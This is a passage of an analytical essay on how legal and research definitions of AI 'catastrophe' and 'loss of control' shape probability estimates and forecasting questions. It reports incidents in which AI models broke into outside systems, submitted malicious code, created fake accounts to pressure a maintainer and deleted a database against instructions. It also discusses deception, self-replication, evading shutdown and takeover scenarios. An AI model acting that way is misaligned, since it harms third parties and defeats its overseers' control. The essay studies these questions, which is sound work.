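Legislators have written definitions too, and theirs start at a much lower level of harm. California's SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and assess catastrophic risks, took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text is available in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

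- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The law excludes some risks, including those from lawful activities of the federal government.

A Californian regulator and an FRI forecaster can both speak of the probability of an AI "catastrophe" and mean different events. The regulator's threshold is 50 people, while the forecaster's is ten per cent of humanity, which is over 16 million times as many.

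SB 53's definition is fairly precise about the harm, but phrases such as "materially contribute" and "single incident" are vague. If an AI system attacks twenty hospitals over three months and five patients die in each, the definition leaves unclear whether that is one incident with a hundred deaths or twenty incidents with five each. This ambiguity is tolerable in a law because a court could resolve it. A forecaster can't get a ruling in advance, and would do better to write a rule into the question, such as counting attacks by the same system within a year as one incident.

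The law also applies "catastrophic" to a risk, not an outcome. A company has to judge whether such a risk is foreseeable and material, and its duties follow from that judgement whether or not anybody dies. Asking for the probability of a catastrophic risk would therefore mean asking for the probability of a probability. A forecaster can instead estimate the probability of the incident the definition describes.

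Paraphrases have already changed the law's definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an explanation of the law, lists the 50 deaths and the three kinds of behaviour as four alternatives. Read literally, that list would include a model that evades its developer's control and harms nobody. The explanation also changes the threshold to "50 or more", which includes an incident with exactly 50 victims that the law would exclude.

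An earlier draft of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people instead of more than 50, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, changed too. In the bill the state legislature passed in June 2025, a "critical harm" meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, so the figure of 100 may no longer apply. The bill was also stricter than SB 53 about causes. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A forecasting question about "critical harm under the RAISE Act" should therefore quote the definition and give its date.

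### What the definition does to the number

The 2022 tournament asked the same people about both of its outcomes, so it shows how much the definition matters. These are the median probabilities that AI would cause each one by 2100:

| | Catastrophe (more than 10% die within five years) | Extinction (fewer than 5,000 left) |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Domain experts | 12% | 3% |

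The superforecasters' probability estimate for catastrophe was 5.6 times their estimate for extinction. The experts' estimate for catastrophe was, in turn, 5.6 times that of the superforecasters. The choice of definition therefore affected the estimate about as much as the choice of forecasters.

Without the definitions, the two groups could appear to agree or to differ widely, because a newspaper could report any of their four estimates as the risk of "AI catastrophe". The superforecasters' 2.13% for catastrophe is close to the experts' 3% for extinction, but their 0.38% for extinction is about a thirtieth of the experts' 12% for catastrophe.

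The 2023 study shows something similar on a larger scale. FRI brought together two groups that disagreed strongly: eleven "skeptics" (mostly superforecasters) and eleven "concerned" domain experts. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent 31. By the end, the skeptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%.

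Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of harms from AI over the next thousand years: human extinction, a 50% fall in population, or a fall in average self-reported well-being to below 4 out of 10. The skeptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%, whereas their estimates on the narrower question differed by more than a hundredfold.

The second question changed both the outcome and the time limit, so the study can't separate their effects, and it doesn't establish that the two groups agreed all along and only used words differently. The skeptics spread their probability more evenly over the thousand years, and their median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. This suggests that the longer time limit explains a good part of the change.

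If the skeptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, roughly 30% × 77/1000 = 2.3% would fall before 2100. The longer period would then have multiplied their number by 13, and the wider outcome by 19. But if they thought almost all of the risk came after 2400, the longer period would explain much more of the difference. To separate the two effects, the organisers would also have had to ask about existential catastrophe within a thousand years and about the wider harms by 2100.

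The well-being threshold shows another drawback of measurable definitions. If an AI system kept people contented by manipulating them, they might report 9 out of 10, and a survey would then find no catastrophe in a world that many readers would call one. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, lists the effect of better definitions as an open question and acknowledges that its definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about good and bad futures.

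The 2026 panel has the widest spread. The median expert gave a 62% probability that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in one event by the end of 2050. For an AI-related catastrophe on the 10% scale by the same date, the median was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. By 2100, those medians rise to 2% and 10%. The survey's median probability of an AI disaster by 2050 could therefore be reported as 1%, 5% or 62%, depending on the definition of disaster and the assumed pace of AI progress.

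Fixed thresholds also allow some comparisons. The 12% from the tournament's domain experts in 2022 and the 2% to 10% from the 2026 panel refer to nearly the same event, so differing definitions of "catastrophe" can't explain much of the gap. However, the panels had different members, and the 2026 figures depend on a scenario.

### How AI researchers' answers moved with the wording

Surveys of AI researchers began with looser questions. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts about the consequences of superintelligent AI, and the experts gave about a one in three chance that it would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Two experts could agree about every event of the next century and still disagree about whether the outcome was bad.

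Grace and colleagues deliberately varied the question wording in the largest survey since then, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They invited people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, replied in October 2023. Everyone who reached this part of the survey saw a general question about how good or bad advanced AI would be, one of three questions about extinction, or both.

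| Event | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run impact of AI that outperforms people at every task is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

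The second event is narrower than the first. If people lose control of AI systems and go extinct, then AI advances have caused extinction, but AI advances could also cause it while people remain in control, for instance in a war. So nobody should give the second event a higher probability than the first, yet the group asked about the second gave a higher median and a higher mean. The difference in means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance would rarely produce it. A likely explanation is that naming a specific route to an outcome makes it seem more probable, as Tversky and Koehler found for causes of death.

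The last row is even odder because it has the lowest mean in the table. "Extremely bad" covers more than extinction or disempowerment, and the question assumes that the advanced AI exists, both of which should raise the number. The format may have lowered it by reminding respondents of good outcomes, since they had to divide 100% among outcomes that ranged from extremely good to extremely bad.

Adding a deadline of 100 years lowered the mean by 1.8 percentage points and left the median at 5%. The researchers may think that if AI destroys humanity, it will do so within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the date. Their answers don't show which explanation is right.

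Readers have described these results even more loosely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the 14.4% as the researchers' estimate of "extinction risk within 100 years" and leaves out disempowerment. That description would be wrong for a researcher who gave 1% to extinction and 13% to disempowerment.

Two surveys from 2026 reused the first question. At a public event at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a version with the word "unimpeded" added in brackets. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% before the event. It attributes the gap from 16.2% to several differences, including the self-selected audience, the added word, the use of ranges for answers and two years of progress in AI. As with FRI's thousand-year question, too much changed to tell how much of the gap came from the wording.

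In November, Kauk asked 241 AI language models the original question word for word (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers in 2023.

The models' agreement does not show that the question is clear. 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks they probably echo what people have written. Models that learned from the same published polls could all answer 10% even if their answers referred to no definite event, just as two assessors could both say 20% about an undefined outbreak.

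### Does a loose number still tell us something?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the varied meanings of "doom" among the reasons estimates differ so much, but still defends the estimates as important inputs to policy. It argues that the risk deserves serious attention when people who know the field, including some who built the systems, put substantial probability on terrible outcomes. If someone says 20%, they are clearly worried, whatever "doom" means.

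This is right for some decisions. An official deciding whether to fund AI safety research might act on any probability above 0.1%, and most of the estimates are above that on most readings. Even the skeptics in FRI's study thought their low numbers were alarming. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The vagueness doesn't matter for a decision like that, just as it didn't matter for the cereal when two readings gave 5% and 6%.

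For other decisions, it does matter. Suppose a government is weighing a treaty that would halt work on superintelligence, and an adviser estimates the benefit by multiplying a 20% p(doom) by 8.3 billion people, which gives 1.7 billion expected deaths. If the expert behind the 20% meant 2% for extinction and 18% for a future in which everyone lives but machines are in charge, the expected deaths are 166 million. If the expert mostly feared terrorists using existing AI systems, the treaty might prevent few of the deaths. The government would need the separate probabilities to judge the treaty, and the expert had them in mind before adding them up.

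Defenders can also point out that a vague question, asked repeatedly in the same words, can track changes in opinion, as consumer confidence polls do. The surveys of AI researchers give this only mixed support. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean answer to the question about future AI advances hardly changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%, while the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, so whether researchers became less worried depends on the question. The 2022 figure of 15.7% comes from only 149 people, so a real change of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

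The best argument for asking people for a p(doom) is that more precise questions leave out some of the outcomes they fear. A person who mainly fears permanent dictatorship has to answer close to zero to FRI's question about existential catastrophe, and a reader could wrongly conclude that they aren't worried. Asked for a p(doom), the same person might say 30%, which better reflects how they feel. But a listener who fears extinction will take that as a 30% chance of extinction, and neither will notice the misunderstanding unless one of them asks what the other means.

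A precise definition of the event does not fix every problem with these estimates, such as their sensitivity to how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when people first saw examples of very small odds. A precise definition does let people check the answers when the date is near enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 tournament questions that could be resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well. Nobody can score a p(doom) that way, even after the fact, unless the person who gave it says which outcomes count as doom.

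## Applying the test to "loss of control"

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe expect it to start with humans losing control of an AI system. Loss of control looks easier to define than doom, because nobody has to put a value on humanity's future. Governments and expert bodies have defined it, but their definitions describe different events, and a clairvoyant who knew every fact would still have to ask what most of them mean.

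### Four official definitions

Companies that develop general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a Code of Practice. The Code requires the makers of the most advanced models to assess loss of control as one of four "systemic risks". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), an engineering analysis, quotes the Code's definition, which covers risks from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a ...".

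The International AI Safety Report is a review of the evidence by experts from many countries. Its 2025 edition defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in the US Congress that treats a "loss-of-control scenario" as one kind of "adverse AI incident". It would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely such incidents are. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, quote the bill's definition. An AI system meets it by doing any one of seven things:

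- behaving contrary to its instructions or programming
- breaking rules that its designers or operators set
- changing its rules or safety constraints without authorisation
- operating beyond the scope that people intended
- pursuing goals that people did not intend
- subverting oversight or shutdown
- otherwise behaving unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity"

RAND, a research organisation that advises governments, published the fourth definition. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses "loss of control" for situations in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences".

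This is what a clairvoyant would have to ask about each one:

| | EU Code | Safety Report | Senate bill | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose control? | Any human's, or the developer's? | Nothing to ask, because "anyone's" covers everybody | Whose intentions count if designers and operators disagree? | Oversight by the company, the user or the government? |
| Over what? | One running copy, or every copy? | Everything the system does, or only some of it? | Almost nothing to ask | Which systems are "autonomous"? |
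| How reliably? | How many failures are too many? | Does partial control count as control? | Nothing to ask, because one failure is enough | What is "adequately"? |
| For how long? | A minute, or for good? | How long must the system run free? | Nothing to ask, because a moment is enough | Long enough to cause what? |
| With what way back? | Does it matter if people can recover? | Clear to whom (2025)? How costly (2026)? | Nothing to ask | Does it matter if people can recover? |

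The bill's definition does best in this table, which is a little surprising because it looks the loosest. Almost any misbehaviour satisfies it, so it leaves few borderline cases.

### What the EU's wording leaves open

Suppose a model follows 99.9% of its instructions. Someone who gives it one instruction a day will see it fail about once every three years and would probably call it reliable. A company that gives it a million instructions a day will see a thousand failures a day and might not call it reliable.

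The word "or" causes more trouble than "reliably" because it can be read in two ways. In ordinary speech, someone who has lost the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model has lost at least one of these abilities. But the phrase could also mean losing all three, just as someone who has lost the ability to read or write can do neither. On the second reading, a model that ignores its instructions is still under control as long as somebody can switch it off.

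"A model" can mean one running copy or all of them. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download them and run a copy, so nobody can shut down every copy. If the Code means all copies, each such release is a loss of control, even if the model is too weak to hurt anybody.

A definition of loss of control also needs to specify which humans lose it. Suppose criminals steal a model and use it for fraud. The developer can no longer direct it, but the criminals can. Under the Safety Report's phrase "anyone's control", this is not loss of control, because the criminals control the model. It is under the definition Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) use in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, which is the point where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Including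 "predict" makes this definition very broad, since developers have never been able to predict everything a chatbot will write. Uuk and colleagues then restrict their study to systems that seek power and resist correction, so a system that is merely unpredictable meets their definition but falls outside their study.

### The way back to control

Whether a situation meets the 2025 Safety Report's condition of "no clear path" depends on what whoever is judging it knows. Suppose an AI system takes over the computers that run a country's ports in 2040, and nobody knows how to remove it until an engineer finds a way in 2041. Everybody at the ports in 2040 would have said that there was no path, but the clairvoyant knew the engineer would succeed and would have called the path clear. The term "existential catastrophe" raises the same choice between judging before the fact and after it.

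Stix and colleagues discuss a published scenario in which an AI system locks human administrators out of critical systems, and operations at hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline and slowly recover. Stix and colleagues count this as loss of control under the 2025 wording, because recovery was possible but the path to it wasn't clear. A reader who thinks shutting the systems down is a very clear path to recovery would disagree.

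The 2026 wording is better for assigning a probability because people can measure a cost. But the experts gave no figure, and it isn't obvious which cost to use. Suppose a government shuts down its power grid for a week to stop an AI system that has done little damage so far. Regaining control was extremely costly, but a cheaper method might have worked. The clairvoyant would need to know whether to count the cost of the cheapest recovery or the one the government chose.

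Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases an emergency plan on whether recovering control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". If it would be extremely costly, governments need plans to contain the system, which in the worst cases means shutting down networks or power. If it would be impossible, only work done beforehand can help. Gruetzemacher argues that such work, for example giving power stations physical shut-off switches that only humans control, can turn an impossible recovery into a costly one. If so, whether control can be recovered depends partly on what people have built by then. Anyone giving a probability of irrecoverable loss of control should therefore state what preparations they assume, just as the rice question had to state the legal limit.

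The new wording has not replaced the old one everywhere. Six months after the Safety Report's 2026 edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still defined loss of control by the lack of a "clear path".

### Two incidents from 2026

"An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration gave them internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment.

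The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" in October 2026. In a July test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to the institute, no harm resulted. When its researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

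The table adds a 2025 case that Stix and colleagues discuss, in which an AI coding system wiped a production database despite instructions not to change anything.

| Event | EU Code | Safety Report (both wordings) | Senate bill | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models break into outside systems during tests | Disputed | No | Probably yes | Disputed |
| Claude Mythos 5 attacks a software project and pressures its maintainer | Disputed | No | Probably yes | Disputed |
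| A coding system deletes a database against instructions | Disputed | No | Probably yes | Probably not |

The Safety Report's column is easy to fill in. Testers could presumably stop a model by ending the test, so they had a simple and clear way to regain control. The 2026 edition also explicitly distinguishes its loss-of-control scenarios from today's cases of AI systems behaving in unintended ways.

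Under the bill, the first two events went beyond the operators' intended scope, and the third went against instructions. But "otherwise" in the last item could imply that all seven items describe behaviour harmful to humanity, in which case none of the three events would count.

Readers of the EU Code could disagree about whether Anthropic's four cases count as loss of control. Some could argue that they do, because the testers did not want the models to attack strangers and failed to stop them. Anthropic's finding of recklessness supports this reading. Others could reply that the testers asked the models to hack and had exposed the targets through a misconfiguration. In the institute's replay, the model attacked after learning that the target was real, which looks worse, but telling a model that a target is real is different from ordering it to stop. If loss of control requires humans to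 lose all three of the Code's abilities, neither 2026 incident qualifies, provided that the testers could still switch the models off.

Stix and colleagues accept that the deleted database fits the Code's wording but argue that the drafters can't have meant to include it, because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market. They are probably right about what the drafters meant. But the market condition appears in a different part of the Code, so a forecaster who sees only the definition won't know about it.

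The dispute over RAND's definition is about the word "potentially". Malicious code in a public repository can spread to every program that uses it, so one reader could see it as potentially catastrophic, while another could point out that no catastrophe occurred. The clairvoyant knows what happened, but would still have to ask how likely a catastrophe must have been to count as potential.

Suppose a pollster asked in December 2026 for the probability of a loss of control by 2030. Someone using the bill's definition could answer 100%, because a loss of control in that sense has already happened. Someone using the Safety Report's definition could answer 3%, even if the two agreed about every fact.

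A definition can leave much less room for argument. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance that one of them would do so by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute didn't count this because the models had already been released. One could argue that the question should have covered such an order, but its wording clearly excluded it.

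### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues wanted policymakers to stop using "loss of control" for both a deleted database and human extinction. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies and picked out scenarios, or passages that explain in detail how an AI system could cause some outcome. They kept the 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions: the EU Code's, the bill's, the 2025 Safety Report's and the Singapore Consensus's. Of these, 12 were concrete enough to estimate an economic cost. They took half of the costs from published estimates of similar disasters and roughly calculated the other half themselves.

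They then described each scenario by its severity, which is how many people it affects and how badly, and by its persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. From this they derived three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, is easy to contain, and costs less than about $1.4 billion.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here, including pandemics, a war and infrastructure failures.
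- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. The other four scenarios belong here, and all of them end in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues don't regard deviation as loss of control at all. On the damage reported so far, both 2026 incidents are deviations.

The $1.4 billion comes from a 2011 assessment in which the US Department of Homeland Security listed the losses that make an event nationally significant. For cyberattacks on data, the threshold was $1 billion, which Stix and colleagues adjusted for inflation. For earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, it was $100 million. If an AI system attacked a power company and caused $500 million of damage, the department would have called this a national event, but it would be only a deviation under Apollo's taxonomy.

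The 12 scenarios don't support that particular line either. Stix and colleagues plot them on a scale from 0 to 100, calculated as

100 × log(cost in dollars) / log(550 trillion)

where $550 trillion is their figure for human extinction. The $1.4 billion line falls at 62 on this scale. The cheapest scenario costs about $30 billion, which puts it at 71, so a line at $5 billion or $20 billion would have separated the scenarios from today's incidents just as well. The lack of small scenarios also says little about what "loss of control" means, because people who write detailed scenarios about AI mostly write about disasters.

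Money is a doubtful measure of persistence. Stix and colleagues use the same dollar figure for severity and for persistence, so all 12 scenarios lie on the diagonal of their graph. One AI system might cause a $50 billion blackout before an engineer switches it off the same afternoon. Another might copy itself onto thousands of servers, where nobody can ever remove it, and use $1 million of electricity a year. After fifty years the second system would have cost $50 million, so by cost it would be a deviation and the blackout would be a bounded loss of control, even though people regained control only of the system that caused the blackout.

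Stix and colleagues defend the measure with evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions cost more. That evidence is useful for comparing one blackout with another, but it can't show how hard it is to remove a system that hasn't done much harm yet. They concede that severity and persistence don't always cost the same and that money may not be a perfect proxy.

A permanent takeover that kills nobody has no clear place in the taxonomy. It isn't bounded loss of control, because people can't undo it. Stix and colleagues mostly describe strict loss of control as extinction, though they sometimes give extinction only as an example. If the AI systems made everybody richer, as in the world of 2090 described earlier, the economic cost would be negative.

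Specialists have interpreted the categories differently. Uuk and colleagues summarise bounded loss of control as having "high severity and low persistence", whereas Stix and colleagues call it difficult to contain, possibly at great cost.

Stix and colleagues write that none of their boundaries are exact, and Apollo Research's summary of the work, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), calls the taxonomy "approximate rather than numerically sharp". Although the taxonomy is useful as vocabulary, because an official who hears "bounded" will not think of extinction or a deleted database, assigning a probability requires sharp boundaries. "An AI system will cause more than $1.4 billion of damage in one event before 2035" comes close to passing the clairvoyance test, but it is about damage rather than loss of control, since an AI system could cause that damage while doing exactly what its owner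 wanted.

### Grades in place of a probability

Researchers have also tried grading the warning signs or the evidence instead of defining one event. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It tracks seven indicators, including deception, manipulation and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and sorts its findings into levels from 0 to 5. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests. The description of Level 4 lists widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

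The UK AI Security Institute's incident could be rated near the bottom or near the top of the scale. It happened in a test, which suggests Level 1, but the target was a real software project. The fake accounts look like deception and manipulation, and slipping malicious code into a project is arguably an attempt to gain unauthorised access. Three indicators in one case would make it Level 4 if meeting any one of the listed conditions is enough.

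The think tank also argues that decision-makers should treat loss of control as a security priority even if the worst-case scenario has only a 5% probability. That may be right, but nobody can tell whether the probability is that high without knowing what the worst case is.

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judged how well each study measured what it was supposed to measure. They conclude overall that loss of control is "weakly plausible", and explain more than once that this describes the strength and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. They were right to include this warning, but it will get lost when others quote the verdict, and "weakly plausible" sounds a lot like "unlikely". Benford and colleagues barred EFSA's assessors from using "likely"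 without a number for this reason.

### When is it a takeover?

Some participants in a 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute most feared AI taking over without necessarily killing anyone. To try to capture this fear, the researchers asked by what year, if ever, people would expect to agree that AI had displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future" and was at least as dominant over humans as humans were over other species in 2023.

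A clairvoyant would first need to know which species the question means. In 2023, humans could have wiped out the last rhinos within months, but they had been trying and failing to get rid of rats for centuries. The question also asks when the respondent will agree with a statement, so each respondent is predicting a different event, a change in their own opinion. Part of the gap between the skeptics' median year of 2450 and the concerned group's 2045 could come from differences in what it would take to convince each group, although it is hard to believe that this explains four centuries.

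Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in an online discussion that the wording covers futures that people would welcome. Humans might defer to AI advisers that represent their interests, or carefully choose AI successors that share their values. If humans slowly turn themselves into machines, it isn't clear whether AI has displaced anybody. Josh Rosenberg, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Jhrosenberg, replied that the question was highly imperfect and that takeover had been difficult to define. The team had at first wanted a definition of existential catastrophe closer to Toby Ord's, but couldn't find satisfying criteria for deciding whether a permanent dystopia had occurred.

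Greenblatt suggested testing instead whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. This is closer to what people fear because it depends on the systems' power, not on how they use it. But it concerns something that may never happen, so the clairvoyant's records might not contain the answer. An obedient AI system that runs a country's water supply might also pass the test if it could poison everybody. Greenblatt therefore added that humans must not have intended the AI systems as their successors, or must have reason to regret the choice. That brings back the problem of whose regret counts, and Greenblatt found it unfortunate that the definition had to be so complex.

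### Losing influence gradually

In all of these cases, we might be able to identify the day something went wrong. That is harder with gradual disempowerment, a scenario Jan Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025. In it, people hand over more and more of the economy, culture and government to AI, usually for sensible reasons, until humans have little influence left. This can happen without any AI system rebelling or breaking a rule.

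Experts don't agree on whether this is loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes it as a possible route, and Gruetzemacher classifies it as "accidental" loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets aside "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely too much on AI, and discusses similar scenarios in a section on human autonomy. Uuk and colleagues also exclude passive loss, and Stix and colleagues leave out disempowerment because it is too uncertain for their method.

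The Senate bill's definition of loss of control probably includes a trivial accident such as a deleted database, but it would exclude gradual disempowerment, which many people would regard as the end of human control. Every AI system could follow its instructions, stay within its intended scope and accept being shut down while that happened. The EU Code's definition would exclude it too, because somebody could direct, modify or shut down each model, even though people would depend on the models too much to shut them all down at once.

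A clairvoyant could report every vote, contract and court ruling of the century, but couldn't say when humans lost control without knowing how much influence they must lose for it to count. The Safety Report's 2026 wording offers one way to set a threshold, since the cost of going back to a world without AI would presumably rise as people came to depend on it. Suppose switching the systems off in 2030 would cost 1% of a year's world output, and an assessor's middle estimate is that this cost doubles every five years. On that estimate, humans lose control in 2042 if "extremely costly" means 5% of output, and in 2058 if it means 50%.

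The assessor will be unsure about the doubling time. Suppose the uncertainty is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a spread of 0.5. To reach 5% by 2050, the cost has to double at least every 8.6 years, and to reach 50% it has to double at least every 3.5 years. The probabilities are

Φ(ln(8.6/5)/0.5) ≈ 86% and Φ(ln(3.5/5)/0.5) ≈ 25%

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a point. The assessor could honestly report either number as the probability of gradual loss of control by 2050.

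Gradual disempowerment is still a meaningful idea, because a slow process can have a clear beginning and end even if nobody can date the middle. Stix and colleagues leave it out, but they still warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem". But anyone who gives a probability for disempowerment has to choose a threshold, and people who think influence matters for its own sake will not accept one measured in money.

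### Why a law might want a broad definition

A legal definition mostly determines who has to do something, and vagueness does less harm there than in a probability estimate. Suppose it costs a company €100,000 to investigate and report an incident, and an early warning of a real danger saves €100 million. Reporting is then worthwhile if more than one incident in a thousand is a real warning, so the definition can cover many trivial incidents. A narrow definition, such as Apollo's $1.4 billion threshold, would let a company stay silent about dozens of small failures before a big one.

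A broad definition would be a poor trigger for drastic action because it would include cases where real danger is unlikely. If shutting down a country's networks costs €10 billion and prevents €100 billion of damage when the danger is real, it is worthwhile only if the probability of danger exceeds 10%. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and recommend that governments agree on a shared definition. One definition may not be enough, since the duty to report and the power to shut things down need different definitions.

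The EU's rules already tie some duties to clearer events than "loss of control". According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's guide, companies must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. A company whose model has broken into someone else's system doesn't need to decide whether it has "lost control" before the five days start, although it may dispute whether the breach was "serious". The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

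Stix and colleagues worry that under a broad definition, officials could receive hundreds of reports of "loss of control" about chatbots that ignored their instructions, and give less attention to the one that matters. This is a reasonable worry, but a regulator can use Apollo's three degrees to sort reports by severity after they arrive, whereas a narrow definition may keep some reports from being filed at all.

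The argument that a legal definition only has to trigger duties is weaker when those duties include estimating probabilities. Companies that sign the EU Code commit to estimating the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the Department of Energy a similar task. If the bill is read literally, the answer has to be practically 100%, and the senators would learn nothing about the scenarios that worried them. Under the Code, one company could report 100% by counting every ignored instruction, while another with the same model and evidence could report 0.1% by counting only a model that nobody can shut down. Without changing the law, regulators could keep the broad wording for reports and issue separate guidance on which event companies should estimate.

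## Rewriting AI risk questions so that they pass

A regulator who wants comparable probabilities from several companies has to ask them all about the same event. "Will we lose control of AI by 2035?" is too ambiguous for this. "Lose control" is vague, "we" could mean one company or all of humanity, and "by 2035" could mean before the year starts or before it ends.

### Eight choices

A drafter can repair the question by making eight choices. The last column shows one possible repair.

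| Choice | What the draft leaves open | One way to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What has to happen | An AI system keeps running after its operator tries to stop it |
| Threshold | How much, or for how long | At least seven days |
| Time window | When it has to happen | It starts between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2035 |
| Place | Where it has to happen | Anywhere in the world |
| Attribution rule | What part AI has to play | Nobody is deliberately keeping the system running |
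| Conditions | Which laws and policies to assume | Whatever laws are in force at the time |
| Judge | Who settles it, and on what evidence | Seven named people, using anything published by the end of 2037 |
| Borderline cases | What to do when the evidence is unclear | The answer is no unless most judges think yes is more likely |

The question should ask about an outcome that matters to a decision somebody has to make. A company considering installing shut-off switches needs to know how often systems fail to stop. A finance ministry considering insuring against AI accidents needs to know how much damage those accidents might do.

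The phrase "whatever laws are in force" suits a general forecast, but a government deciding whether to require shut-off switches needs two probabilities, one with the requirement and one without, as with the legal limit for rice.

The answer to a question can depend on who judges it. METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automating AI research in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anyone who writes a question about such a threshold has to state whether the company or the reviewer decides, and whether "plausible" is enough for a yes.

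### What counts as caused by AI

Attribution is the hardest of the eight choices, because AI systems rarely act alone. Suppose an AI system schedules maintenance for a power company in 2031. To save money, it switches off a safety device that the company had told it to leave alone. An engineer sees the warning and ignores it. Then a storm hits, the grid fails, and 600 people die in the blackout.

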